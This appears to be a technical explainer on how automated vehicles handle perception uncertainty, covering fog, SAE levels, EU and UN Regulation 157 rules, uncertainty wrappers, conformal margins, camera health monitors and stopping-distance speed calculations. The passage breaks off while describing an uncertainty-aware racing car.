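# Graded driving responses to perception uncertainty in automated vehicles

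## Perception warnings and the possible driving responses

An automated vehicle drives using a model of its surroundings that software builds from cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Fog, low sun or a strange object on the road can make this model unreliable. In a graded response, the vehicle keeps driving itself but slows down, leaves more room or gives up some manoeuvres, and the strength of the change depends on how uncertain the model has become. In a binary response, the vehicle either carries on unchanged or gives up driving, by stopping or asking a person to take over.

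*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) divides the driving software into perception, planning and control. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the world, such as a pedestrian standing still at the kerb. Planning chooses what to do about the pedestrian, and control turns that choice into steering and braking. The description is never certain. Some perception software gives a probability to each possible state (standing, about to walk). Other software gives only a best guess, and engineers have to judge from test results how often it is wrong. Graded responses act mostly on planning. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amends the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, classes the choice of speed and the decision to overtake as "tactical" functions, and the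 small corrections that hold a lane or a gap as "operational" ones. A perception warning changes the tactical choices, while the operational corrections continue as before.

The warning comes from a perception monitor, software that estimates during the drive how far the planner can rely on the perception output. The monitor produces an uncertainty estimate, a number or distribution for how likely an output is to be wrong and by how much. Ideally it would measure the chance that perception has missed something, but a missed pedestrian does not appear in the output. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for a vehicle approaching a crosswalk and suggests two kinds of substitute measure: uncertainty estimates from the perception model, such as how much the outputs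 of several neural networks differ for the same scene, and conditions that affect perception, such as weather, time of day and the vehicle's speed. Engineers still have to convert these measures into a quantity that a planner can use. A monitor may miss a real loss of perception, or it may raise a false alarm, a warning when perception was good enough for the situation.

### Who can take control

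A vehicle's possible responses to a warning depend on whether anyone is there to take over. The engineering society SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the roles of the person and the system rather than what either actually does, so a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver.

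In a driver-supervised system (Level 2), the software steers and sets the speed, but the person remains the driver. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a chart from an American education campaign, describes constant supervision as the person's duty at this level, so a warning goes to someone who should already be watching. At Level 3, the person may attend to other things but must take the wheel when the system requests a handover, which regulators call a "transition demand". The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for one such system, automated lane keeping, on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. At Level 4, the vehicle drives within its limits without relying on a person to take over. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the main EU text on driverless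 vehicles, a remote operator may confirm a manoeuvre proposed by a vehicle at standstill, or ask it to stop. The operator may not drive the vehicle, so a driverless vehicle in trouble cannot hand over the driving.

Those limits are the system's operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the manufacturer designed it for. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of new UN rules, lists what a manufacturer must describe, including geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and the behaviour of other traffic. The EU text also requires the vehicle itself to recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog and light intensity, and to anticipate leaving its ODD.

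When a driverless vehicle reaches its limits, EU law requires a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a minimal risk condition, a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The 2026 UN rules call this a "mitigated risk condition". Engineers also use a broader term, safe state, for any condition of a machine in which the remaining risk is acceptable. A stopped car is in a safe state only if it has stopped in a suitable place, and the rules have been slow to reflect this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an April 2026 proposal in which SAE pointed out that the draft UN text did not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that had reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place.

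### Why perception becomes unreliable

Fog scatters light, low sun washes out images and dirt covers lenses. In each case the software receives less information. This shortens the detection range, which is the distance at which the sensors and software reliably detect a relevant object. The software itself may still be working normally.

An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input is sensor data unlike the data used to train the perception model. An overturned lorry or a person in a carnival costume can produce such an input, even if the sensor data is perfectly sharp. Czarnecki and Salay also include data from a sensor whose alignment or calibration differs from that of the sensors used in training, which can make data from an ordinary street differ from the training data. The model still produces an output for an unfamiliar input, but may not mark that output as doubtful.

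Some scenes are ambiguous in themselves, as when a van hides half a pedestrian or a distant shape against a cluttered background could be a person or a post. More training data would help only to a limited extent, because the evidence allows several readings. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a car's view is blocked, its ability to brake and steer is unchanged, but fewer positions and speeds count as safe because someone may be standing behind the obstruction. Human drivers handle this by getting ready to brake before anyone appears.

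The cause of a warning matters because the same response does not resolve all three. Slowing down directly addresses a short detection range. It also helps with an ambiguous scene, which often becomes clearer as the vehicle gets closer and the angle changes. An unfamiliar object may remain unrecognised at any distance. A lower speed then gives the vehicle more time and reduces the force of an impact, but does not make the object easier to identify. In practice the causes overlap. If the training data contained little fog, a foggy image is both poor and unfamiliar, and a monitor that measures only range will underestimate the problem.

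Under EU law, functional safety covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken connector or a camera that no longer delivers images. Operational safety covers hazards that arise without any fault in the system, including missed detections and disturbances such as fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. A vehicle can find many faults by checking its parts against their specifications, but a camera in fog would pass most of these checks.

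Responses to internal faults also differ from responses to external conditions. The United Nations rules for lane keeping require an immediate handover request when a failure means that the system can no longer meet the regulation. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop at once, without giving the driver the usual time to take over. The same rules require the car to adapt its speed to bad weather. Zheng and colleagues find that planners mostly deal with internal faults by switching to a fallback after the fault appears, while for uncertain encounters with other road users they increasingly keep several courses of action open in advance.

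### A motorway in fog

The possible responses can be compared using one example. A car is driving itself along a motorway at 130 km/h, the highest speed that the UN lane-keeping rules permit, when it enters fog and its detection range falls from 150 m to 60 m. The detection ranges are illustrative. Every sensor is working. The drivers ahead and behind can also see less than before. Nothing on board shows whether the fog will last for a few hundred metres or for the rest of the journey.

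The weakest response is to continue driving unchanged. If the warning was a false alarm, this does no harm. If it was correct, the car is moving too fast for what it can detect, and it may detect a stationary vehicle too late to avoid hitting it. The risk falls equally on the people in the car and anyone in front of it.

Slowing down lengthens the occupants' trip. It also makes the car slower than the vehicles behind it, whose drivers have to notice it in the same fog. Regulators already expect automated vehicles to slow down in such conditions. The United Nations text defines a "maximum operational speed", which the system selects for the current weather and state of its sensors. This speed can be well below the top speed the manufacturer declares for ideal conditions.

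Widening the margins means leaving a longer gap to the vehicle in front or more room at the side. The occupants barely notice, but other drivers do, and on a busy motorway they may move into the longer gap, so that the car has to drop back again. If it brakes hard to do so, the vehicles behind may each brake a little harder than the one before, which is why the UN rules call for the distance to be restored without harsh braking. A longer gap does not help with a broken-down car standing alone beyond the 60 m.

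The car can also avoid certain manoeuvres or roads. The UN rules come close to building this in for lane changes. If the system detects no vehicle approaching in the target lane, it must assume that one is there, at the end of its actual rearward detection range and travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. As the range shrinks, the assumed vehicle gets closer, until the lane change is no longer permissible. The occupants may then be stuck behind a lorry or miss their exit. Leaving the motorway means a detour and may take the car onto roads with junctions and pedestrians, where it has more to perceive.

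A handover keeps the journey going with a person at the wheel. Under the UN rules, the car continues to drive during the request. It may slow down but should not normally stop, and it must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car may begin a stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request began, except in a severe failure. Meanwhile, the car still relies on the perception that prompted the request. In fog, the driver, who may have been watching a film, takes over with a view that the fog also limits. The rules list "inclement weather" among the events that call for a handover, but they also require the car to adjust its speed to inclement weather. They set no visibility level at which the car must request a handover instead of only slowing down. The manufacturer declares which situations trigger a request, so it largely decides whether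 the response to fog is graded or binary.

The strongest response is to stop. The car switches on its hazard lights, brakes, normally at no more than 4 m/s², and stops where the risk is lowest in the circumstances. A lane-keeping system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes for this purpose, so it can in principle reach the hard shoulder, but fog may also have shortened the side and rear view it needs for the lane change. Otherwise, the car stops in its own lane, which leaves its occupants stranded on a motorway and the traffic behind approaching a stationary vehicle in fog. The driver of a lane-keeping car then has to drive off manually and cannot switch the system back on until the next engine start. A driverless vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause has gone, which in fog could take hours.

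European lawmakers have recognised the drawbacks of needless stops in one case. Since the 2026 amendment, a car that parks itself need not go into a minimal risk condition when a temporary error in its position makes it appear to have left its domain. The provision covers only valet parking at speeds of up to 30 km/h.

In practice, a car may combine these responses by slowing down, refusing lane changes and asking a driver to take over at the same time. EU law has a single term, "control strategy", that covers both a temporary reduction in top speed and a full stop. Which response a car uses depends largely on how the manufacturer defines the ODD. A driverless car that encounters thick fog has to stop if the ODD excludes such fog, but it may slow down and continue if the ODD includes thick fog at reduced speed.

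### When to grade, and how to show that it is safe

A car that slows down in fog still relies on weakened perception, whereas stopping soon ends that reliance but makes the car an obstacle. Whether a graded response such as slowing is better than a binary one such as stopping depends on how far perception has actually deteriorated, how reliable the monitor is, whether a driver is available and where the car could stop.

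A manufacturer that chooses the graded response also has to show that it is safe, and regulators are making that requirement more explicit. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules are built around a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months. The EU text defines unreasonable risk relative to a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Much of the safety case for a binary response concerns one threshold and what happens after the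 vehicle crosses it. A graded response has a different speed, gap or set of permitted manoeuvres for each level of uncertainty, and each depends on the uncertainty estimate being right.

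## Turning a monitor's warning into a usable quantity

To choose a speed, a planner needs to know how far ahead the software would notice a stopped lorry, and to choose a gap, it needs to know by how many metres the measured distance to the car in front could be wrong. Most perception monitors supply neither figure. They typically output a number without a unit, such as 0.7, and only test data can show whether the vehicle should drive at 100 km/h or 60 km/h at that value.

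### What monitors put out

The most common signal is the detector's own confidence, a score between 0 and 1 that a neural network attaches to each object it recognises. People tend to read 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right, but ordinary training does not make the score match the actual chance. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey from a neighbouring field, defines confidence as *calibrated* if, among all predictions with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. Calibration alone is not enough, because a detector that is right 92% of the time and always reports 0.92 is perfectly calibrated but gives the same score in fog and in sunshine.

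Another signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of networks doing the same task. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a test with a partly hidden stop sign in good weather. The ensemble's average confidence passed the acceptance threshold only within 13.55 m of the sign, a distance that a car at 50 km/h covers in about one second. The networks disagreed most between about 25 m and 10 m. Disagreement plotted against distance is close to something a planner can use, but *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) points out that it carries no guarantee, because several networks can agree and all be wrong.

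An out-of-distribution score rates how unfamiliar an image is. One method, which Czarnecki and Salay mention, trains a network to compress and rebuild images from the training set, then treats any image it rebuilds badly as unfamiliar. The score does not directly measure how hard it is to detect the objects in an image. A lorry painted in an odd pattern may score as unfamiliar and still be easy to detect. A pedestrian in grey in front of a grey wall may be hard to detect even though the image resembles many in the training set.

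Finally, a sensor-health index measures how foggy or dirty the picture from the camera or lidar is, but does not predict what the detector will miss in it.

### From a score to a distance

Czarnecki and Salay propose that perception requirements should state, for each driving scenario, a detection range with bounds on uncertainty and timing. The first step in deriving such a bound from a monitor's score is to decide which failure is dangerous. Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, use the example of a car that estimates how much grip the road gives the car ahead. If the estimate is too low, the follower assumes that the leader cannot brake hard and leaves too small a gap, whereas an estimate that is too high only lengthens the gap. The relevant uncertainty is therefore the chance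 that the estimate is too low, and a general error rate would also count harmless errors. For a car in fog, the corresponding failure is a missed object.

Engineers then measure how often this failure happens at each score level, using recordings that were not used to train the detector or the monitor (held-out data). They group the recordings by score and distance and count the misses. In the calibration step, they replace each score with the miss rate they observed for it.

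The observed rate is itself uncertain, because it comes from a limited number of cases. Engineers can cover this with an upper bound. With $X$ misses in $n$ independent cases, the bound is

$$R_{\text{upper}} = \sup\{R : \Pr(\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)\le X)\ge \delta\}$$

in the notation of *SafeGround* (2026), which applies it to software that operates computer screens. $\mathrm{Bin}(n,R)$ is the number of misses in $n$ cases if the true miss rate is $R$. The bound is the highest true rate that could still produce so few misses with probability $\delta$ or more. For $\delta = 0.01$, the bound holds with 99% confidence. If there were no misses at all, it is simply $1-\delta^{1/n}$.

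Suppose the monitor's score falls in the band for moderate fog, and the engineers have data on 1,000 pedestrian encounters in that band at each distance. These counts are invented.

| Distance | Misses in 1,000 | Observed rate | 99% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–40 m | 0 | 0% | 0.5% |
| 40–60 m | 4 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| 60–80 m | 31 | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| 80–100 m | 160 | 16% | 19% |

If the manufacturer accepts a miss rate of 1%, the observed rates give a detection range of 60 m in this fog, but the upper bounds on those rates give only 40 m. With 40 misses in 10,000 encounters, the observed rate at 40–60 m would be the same, but the bound would drop to 0.6% and the car could use the 60 m range. Some of the speed reduction in the first case is therefore due to limited test data.

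### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, put this kind of bound in separate software around the perception model, which they treat as a closed box. The wrapper uses circumstances such as rain, low sun or a dirty lens to attach to each output an upper bound on the chance that it is wrong. Kläs and Sembach distinguish errors due to the limits of the model, poor input and use outside the intended scope. They have no representative data for the last kind, so they assume in a footnote that outputs outside the scope are never correct.

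The core of a wrapper is a decision tree, which sorts situations by yes-or-no questions about measurable conditions. Each path through the tree ends in a "leaf", a group of similar situations that share one bound. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, built a wrapper for traffic-sign recognition. They added rain, haze, backlight, lens dirt and other defects to images of German signs in realistic combinations, and required at least 200 calibration samples in every leaf and 99.9% confidence. By the formula above, a leaf with 200 samples and no errors supports a bound of 3.4%. The lowest bound they reported, 0.72%, would require about 960 samples with no errors.

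The calibration images in those sample counts came from 392 approaches to a sign, each rendered in 28 settings and cut to ten successive frames. Successive frames of the same sign are far from independent, so a calculation that treats them as independent gives bounds tighter than the evidence allows.

Pedestrians are the more relevant case for speed. In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) added an uncertainty wrapper to YOLOv3, an object detector already old at the time, using a driving simulator with pedestrians up to 25 m away. They calibrated the wrapper on about 400,000 samples at 99.99% confidence, and its bounds almost never understated the error. But if the wrapper's decision tree splits at a pedestrian distance of 15 m, a change from 14.9 m to 15.1 m can shift the estimate sharply, and a car that followed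 the estimate directly could brake because of a 20 cm difference. Gerber et al. also tried five softer alternatives. The best, an average over many trees, had a slightly better overall score, but its measure of overconfidence rose from below 0.000001 to 0.059. I think that is a bad trade for a safety function, so the planner would still have to handle the jumps.

Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes a project in which the institute and the automotive engineering firm IAV applied the wrapper to an existing component.

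### Conformal prediction

A wrapper gives the probability that an output is wrong, whereas conformal prediction takes a chosen probability and gives a margin. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it as a way to turn the output of any trained model into a set or interval that contains the truth with, say, 90% probability. The method makes no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024).

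When a car's software measures the distance to the vehicle ahead, overestimates are the dangerous errors. In nine test measurements, the software overestimated the distance by −0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.9 m, where a negative number means that the vehicle was further away than reported. If a tenth measurement is of the same kind, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It has a one in ten chance of being the largest, so a margin of 1.9 m is enough with a probability of 90%. When the software reports 60 m, the planner should therefore use 58.1 m. For 80%, the eighth value, 1.2 m, is enough. In general, the margin is the error at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ among $n$ test errors, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of failure. A probability of 95% requires at least 19 measurements, and 99.9% requires at least 999.

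The argument assumes that the new error is equally likely to take any rank. This holds when the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the nine measurements date from clear days and the tenth comes from fog, where a typical error is 2.5 m, the new error will nearly always rank highest. The margin stays at 1.9 m, so it no longer gives the promised 90% coverage, and nothing in the method shows this. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) also warns that conformal methods may lose their coverage when conditions shift, unless they are extended to handle the change. This is a problem for a monitor, because its warnings are most useful when conditions have just changed.

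Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over possible sets of measurements. In the example, a different set of nine measurements would have given a different margin, and about one set in eight gives a margin that covers less than 80% of future errors ($0.8^9 \approx 0.13$). *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger guarantee for the single predictor that an engineer has.

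Coverage is also an average over conditions. Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, predicted how far a simulated car with damaged steering or drives would stray from its path. Their 90% intervals contained the actual deviation in 90.8% of test cases, but coverage was 94.3% on straighter roads and only 84.8% on curvier ones, where straying matters most. When they calibrated the two groups of roads separately, coverage was 90.5% and 90.8%. Separate calibration could also work for clear weather and fog if the calibration data includes fog and the car can tell which condition it is in. The researchers exclude unfamiliar conditions from their claims and make none about the perception of moving objects.

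Jöckel and colleagues compared conformal prediction with uncertainty wrappers. They found wrappers more reliable for estimating the chance that a particular output is wrong, while combining the two methods gave the best prediction sets. In driving, conformal margins seem suited to position errors, because they come in metres and [planners can build them into their constraints](#), while the wrapper's probabilities seem suited to missed objects.

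### A camera monitor from 2026

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, built a monitor that judges a camera from a single image, without consulting the object detector. A neural network looks for twelve kinds of degradation: fog, rain, snow, low light, defocus, motion blur, glare, darkened corners, lens occlusion, sensor noise, compression artefacts and wrong exposure. It estimates a severity $s_i$ between 0 and 1 for each and combines them into a health index

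$$H=\prod_{i=1}^{12}(1-s_i)^{k_i}$$

where 1 is a healthy image. The exponent $k_i$ expresses how dangerous Aher considers each degradation, from 0.76 for compression to 1.84 for lens occlusion. At a severity of 0.3, compression alone lowers the index to 0.76, fog to 0.63 and lens occlusion to 0.52. Because the formula multiplies, eleven good values cannot hide one bad one, as they could in an average. Aher calls an index below 0.9 "degraded" and suggests a longer following distance there. Below 0.6 it is "critical", which could trigger a handover or a stop.

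Aher trained the network on ordinary driving images with artificial degradations of known severity, and calculated the correct index for each image from the same formula. The network's average error of 0.064 measures how closely it reproduces the formula, whose exponents were a matter of judgement. The error does not link an index of 0.7 to any particular rate of missed objects, so the index is not calibrated in the way a planner needs.

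The early-warning test comes closer to that. Aher raised the severity of each degradation in steps of 0.1 and ran a standard detector, YOLOv8, on the same images. The detector counted as having failed once its average precision, a combined score for finding and locating objects, dropped by 20%. The monitor warned when the index fell below 0.8. The detector failed under seven of the twelve degradations, and the warning came first each time, on average 0.47 severity units earlier. The lead was 0.1 for motion blur, 0.3 for rain and low light, 0.5 for fog and lens occlusion, 0.7 for snow and 0.9 for compression. The detector's own confidence gave no warning before failure, and an out-of-distribution score gave a lead of 0.19.

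How much time a lead in severity gives the car depends on how fast the degradation worsens. If fog thickens evenly from nothing to the maximum over 20 seconds, a lead of 0.5 gives ten seconds of warning, but a splash of mud on the lens leaves no time. A long lead can also mean that the monitor is too sensitive. It warned about compression at a severity of 0.1 or less, where the formula still gives an index of about 0.92. Under the other five degradations, the monitor raised the alarm even though the detector never failed, so those would be false alarms for a car with this detector.

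Without further training, the monitor identified the weather in real photographs of fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%. Aher had no measured health values for these images to compare the index with, and says that each vehicle needs its own thresholds. To set a speed, a manufacturer would still have to record its detector's range at each level of the index and put bounds on the result, as in the pedestrian example.

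### Objects that perception missed

A pedestrian the detector misses has no confidence score and no position error. Aher's monitor can rate individual objects, but only by averaging the uncertainty inside the boxes the detector has drawn. Similarly, a conformal margin around the car ahead does not account for an undetected person standing next to it.

The car can still estimate how likely an error is in a given situation. Gerber and colleagues counted every pedestrian the detector missed as an error, so their bounds include misses. Their tree also uses the pedestrian's distance, which a car cannot measure for someone it has not noticed. But the car could enter a hypothetical distance, for example to estimate how likely the detector would be to miss someone standing 20 m ahead in the current rain. The detection range is the largest distance at which that probability is acceptable. The planner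 can use this range to set a speed, but the range doesn't show whether anyone is there.

Disagreement between sensors can also reveal a particular missed object, for example when radar returns an echo where the camera software reports an empty lane. This requires at least one sensor to detect the object, and fog weakens cameras and lidar together. Radar copes better with fog, but pedestrians reflect it weakly, and bridges and signs produce so many echoes that software often discounts stationary ones. Aher adds that sensors disagree only after one of them has lost something.

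A free-space check marks the ground that the sensors have positively observed to be empty, instead of listing objects. For example, a laser pulse that comes back from the road surface 50 m away shows that nothing blocked its path. Ground without such evidence counts as unknown, and the planner treats it as possibly occupied. Because the check does not have to recognise anything, it also covers objects unlike any in the training images, such as an overturned lorry. In fog, the returns from the road stop at some distance, which directly gives the extent of the confirmed free space in metres. However, wet or very dark asphalt reflects little light back to the sensor, so it can be marked unknown even on a clear night. The check can also miss low objects between two pulses.

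Scene-level visibility is the third source. If the map shows a road sign and the camera first detects it at 55 m instead of the usual 120 m, something has reduced visibility. A large reflective sign is easier to see than a person in dark clothes, so 55 m overestimates how far away the camera would detect such a pedestrian. Weather measurements also help. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, fog density and the height of the sun influenced detection more than the other weather variables did.

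A person whom every sensor misses in good visibility escapes all these checks. Only the miss rate from test data accounts for that case.

### Smoothing and thresholds

Perception outputs vary from frame to frame, and combining several frames makes them more stable. Groß, Kläs and colleagues classified successive images of a traffic sign and combined the results by voting. The error rate fell from 7.89% to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image. Voting made a difference only from the third image onward.

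Combining images reduces uncertainty less than it would if their errors were independent. Three images with an error chance of 8% each would then have a combined error chance of 0.05%, but a dirty lens spoils all three. In the study, estimates that multiplied the chances in this way were badly overconfident, while taking the highest uncertainty of all the frames was safe but overly cautious. The best results came from a wrapper that also used the history, such as how many frames agreed with the vote.

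A warning also needs smoothing, which adds delay. A common method moves the smoothed score a fixed fraction of the way towards each new value. With a fraction of 0.2 and ten frames a second, a raw score that jumps from 0 to 1 lifts the smoothed score past 0.5 on the fourth frame. At 130 km/h the car has travelled 14 m by then.

If the car slows whenever the smoothed score is above 0.5 and speeds up whenever it is below, a score that fluctuates around 0.5 makes it alternate between the two. Engineers avoid this with two thresholds, for example 0.5 to engage the response and 0.2 to release it. After a long warning, the smoothed score in the example takes eight frames, or 0.8 seconds, to drop below 0.2. Many systems would wait a few more seconds before releasing the response, because fog often comes in patches. Releasing late delays the occupants slightly, whereas engaging late leaves less distance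 for braking.

Averaging also has a drawback when the score is an upper bound. Just after conditions worsen, the average is lower than the current bound, so the stated confidence no longer holds. Using the highest bound from the last two seconds avoids this. It responds at once when conditions worsen, but a single bad frame then slows the car for two seconds, which adds to the [false alarms](#).

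A graded response has no single switch, so the same idea applies to the detection range. The planner can accept a shorter range immediately but let it grow again by only a few metres per second.

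## Lowering speed

Once a car has an estimate of its detection range, it can calculate how fast it may drive. From the moment a stationary object comes into range until the car stands still, the car covers two stretches of road. During the reaction time $r$, in which the software recognises the object and the brakes build up pressure, the car continues at speed $v$ and covers $vr$. It then brakes with deceleration $a$ and covers $v^2/2a$. To stop in time, both stretches must fit into the detection range $R$:

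$$vr+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le R$$

This is a quadratic inequality in $v$, and its solution is the highest speed at which the car can still stop:

$$v=a\left(-r+\sqrt{r^2+\frac{2R}{a}}\right)$$

In the motorway example, fog cuts the detection range to 60 m. With firm braking on a dry road (5 m/s²) and a reaction time of 0.5 s, the formula gives a maximum speed of 22.1 m/s, or about 80 km/h. If the car continued at 130 km/h, it would travel 18 m before braking, brake over the remaining 42 m and hit a stationary lorry at about 107 km/h.

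On a wet road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the limit drops to about 63 km/h. A car that assumed a dry road and drove at 80 km/h would hit the lorry at 50 km/h, so the car has to estimate grip as well as sensing range. Reaction time matters less. If the software took 0.4 s longer to confirm an object before braking, the dry-road limit would fall from 80 to 73 km/h.

Because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, the permitted speed falls more slowly than the range. The permitted speed is 54 km/h at a range of 30 m and 36 km/h at 15 m.

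Overestimating the range is dangerous because the car reaches the object before it has finished braking. If the range is $\Delta R$ shorter than assumed, the car hits the object at $\sqrt{2a\,\Delta R}$. On a dry road, an error of 10 m means an impact at 36 km/h and an error of 20 m means one at 51 km/h, whatever speed the car chose. In the invented test counts for moderate fog, the observed miss rates supported a range of 60 m, but the upper bounds on those rates supported only 40 m. A cautious manufacturer would therefore limit the car to 64 km/h instead of 80 km/h until it had more data.

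Slowing down also takes time. Braking from 130 km/h to 80 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about seven seconds and 200 m, and throughout the car is driving faster than its range allows. If fog thickens gradually, a camera monitor such as Aher's could give enough warning. At the edge of a dense fog bank, the car would have to brake harder or learn about the fog in advance, for example from a weather service or the vehicles ahead.

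### The speed table in UN Regulation No. 157

The UN rules for automated lane keeping contain a similar calculation. The manufacturer declares a forward detection range, which limits the top speed it may declare for ideal conditions. The first two columns below come from the UN text, which bases the values above 60 km/h on a deceleration of 5 m/s². The third column gives the reaction time left in each case, calculated from the formula.

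| Declared top speed | Minimum forward detection range | Reaction time left at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| up to 60 km/h | 46 m | 1.1 s |
| 70 km/h | 50 m | 0.6 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 0.5 s |
| 90 km/h | 75 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 0.5 s |
| 110 km/h | 110 m | 0.5 s |
| 120 km/h | 130 m | 0.6 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 0.5 s |

The table uses an assumed system reaction time of about half a second for speeds above 60 km/h. The row for 60 m matches the result for the fog scene.

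The table only governs what a manufacturer may declare. While driving, the regulation requires the system to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle, a stationary road user or a blocked lane from any speed up to its current maximum. Because the detection range and deceleration in the table are not achievable in all conditions, such as on slippery roads, the system must adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range and braking ability (paragraph 7.1.1). Paragraph 5.2.3.2 more generally requires the system to adapt its speed to bad weather and narrow curves.

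Paragraph 7.1.5 requires strategies to detect and compensate for conditions that shorten the detection range. Its examples are preventing activation, switching the system off and returning control to the driver, and reducing speed when visibility is too low. The regulation gives no formula for the reduced speed. The manufacturer describes its strategy and a testing body assesses it, so two approved cars could drive at different speeds in the same fog.

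The system also has to check itself continuously. For example, the regulation suggests confirming that the system has detected an object at its declared range at least once since the car started. This shows that the sensors work, but detecting an object 150 m away an hour ago is no evidence of their range in the present fog.

The regulation protects pedestrians less at high speed. Up to 60 km/h, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. Above 60 km/h, it only needs strategies that reduce the potential for a collision. At 80 km/h in fog, the car would satisfy the stopping rule for a stationary person, but the regulation would not require it to avoid someone crossing.

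These speed and range rules date from the amendments that took effect in January 2023. The four supplements adopted since then, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), deal with matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes, and none of their descriptions mentions the table. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026), which a UN working party sent forward for a vote in June 2026, would make a more consequential change. Regulation No. 157 would not apply to a lane-keeping system that already has approval under the new UN rules for automated driving. Its manufacturer would have to justify the system's speed in fog through its safety case, without the table.

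### More time to look

Driving more slowly than the formula permits gives the car time to observe. An object first becomes visible at 60 m, and the car must start braking when the remaining distance equals its braking distance. The time between these two points is

$$t=\frac{R-v^2/2a}{v}$$

At 80 km/h, the vehicle has about 0.5 s before it must start braking, and its reaction time uses up all of it. At 60 km/h, it has 1.9 s. A camera running at 10 frames per second would deliver five frames in the first case and nineteen in the second.

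As with the traffic-sign images, more frames help less when errors repeat from one frame to the next. Suppose that the detector misses a pedestrian in 30% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all five frames would be 0.24%, and in all nineteen about one in nine billion. Now suppose that 1% of pedestrians wear clothes that the detector never recognises in this fog. The chance of missing a pedestrian in all $n$ frames is then

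$$0.01+0.99\cdot 0.3^n$$

which is 1.24% for five frames and 1.00% for nineteen. Fourteen more frames have removed only a fifth of the risk, and no number of frames can bring it below 1%.

Lower speed also lets the car get closer to an object before it must brake, which may be the more important benefit. At 80 km/h, the car must start braking 49 m from the object, whereas at 60 km/h it can start as late as 28 m away. A pedestrian appears about 1.8 times as tall in the image at 28 m as at 49 m. The image improves even more in fog, because contrast falls exponentially with distance. If a dark coat has 5% of its original contrast left at 60 m, it has about 9% at 49 m and 25% at 28 m. A detector that fails in every frame at 50 m may therefore succeed at 30 m.

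The car should therefore also treat a doubtful object differently from a confirmed one. It can slow down gently while the object is ambiguous and postpone hard braking until the last point at which it could still stop. If the object turns out to be a road sign, slowing down will have delayed the car by a few seconds.

### A racing car that slows down when unsure

The formula requires converting the uncertainty score to a range in metres. A simpler approach maps the score directly to a speed. Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this approach on a driverless car from a British student racing competition, in which coloured cones mark the track.

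A neural network looked at the camera image and predicted the shape of the track ahead. It chose between seven classes: straight, and easy, medium or hard turns to the left or right. An ordinary classifier distributes its confidence over the individual classes. This one was a random-set neural network, which can also assign confidence to a group of classes, such as "medium left or hard left", without deciding between them. To obtain a single number, the software converted the result into probabilities $p_i$ for the seven classes and calculated their entropy,

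$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{7}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

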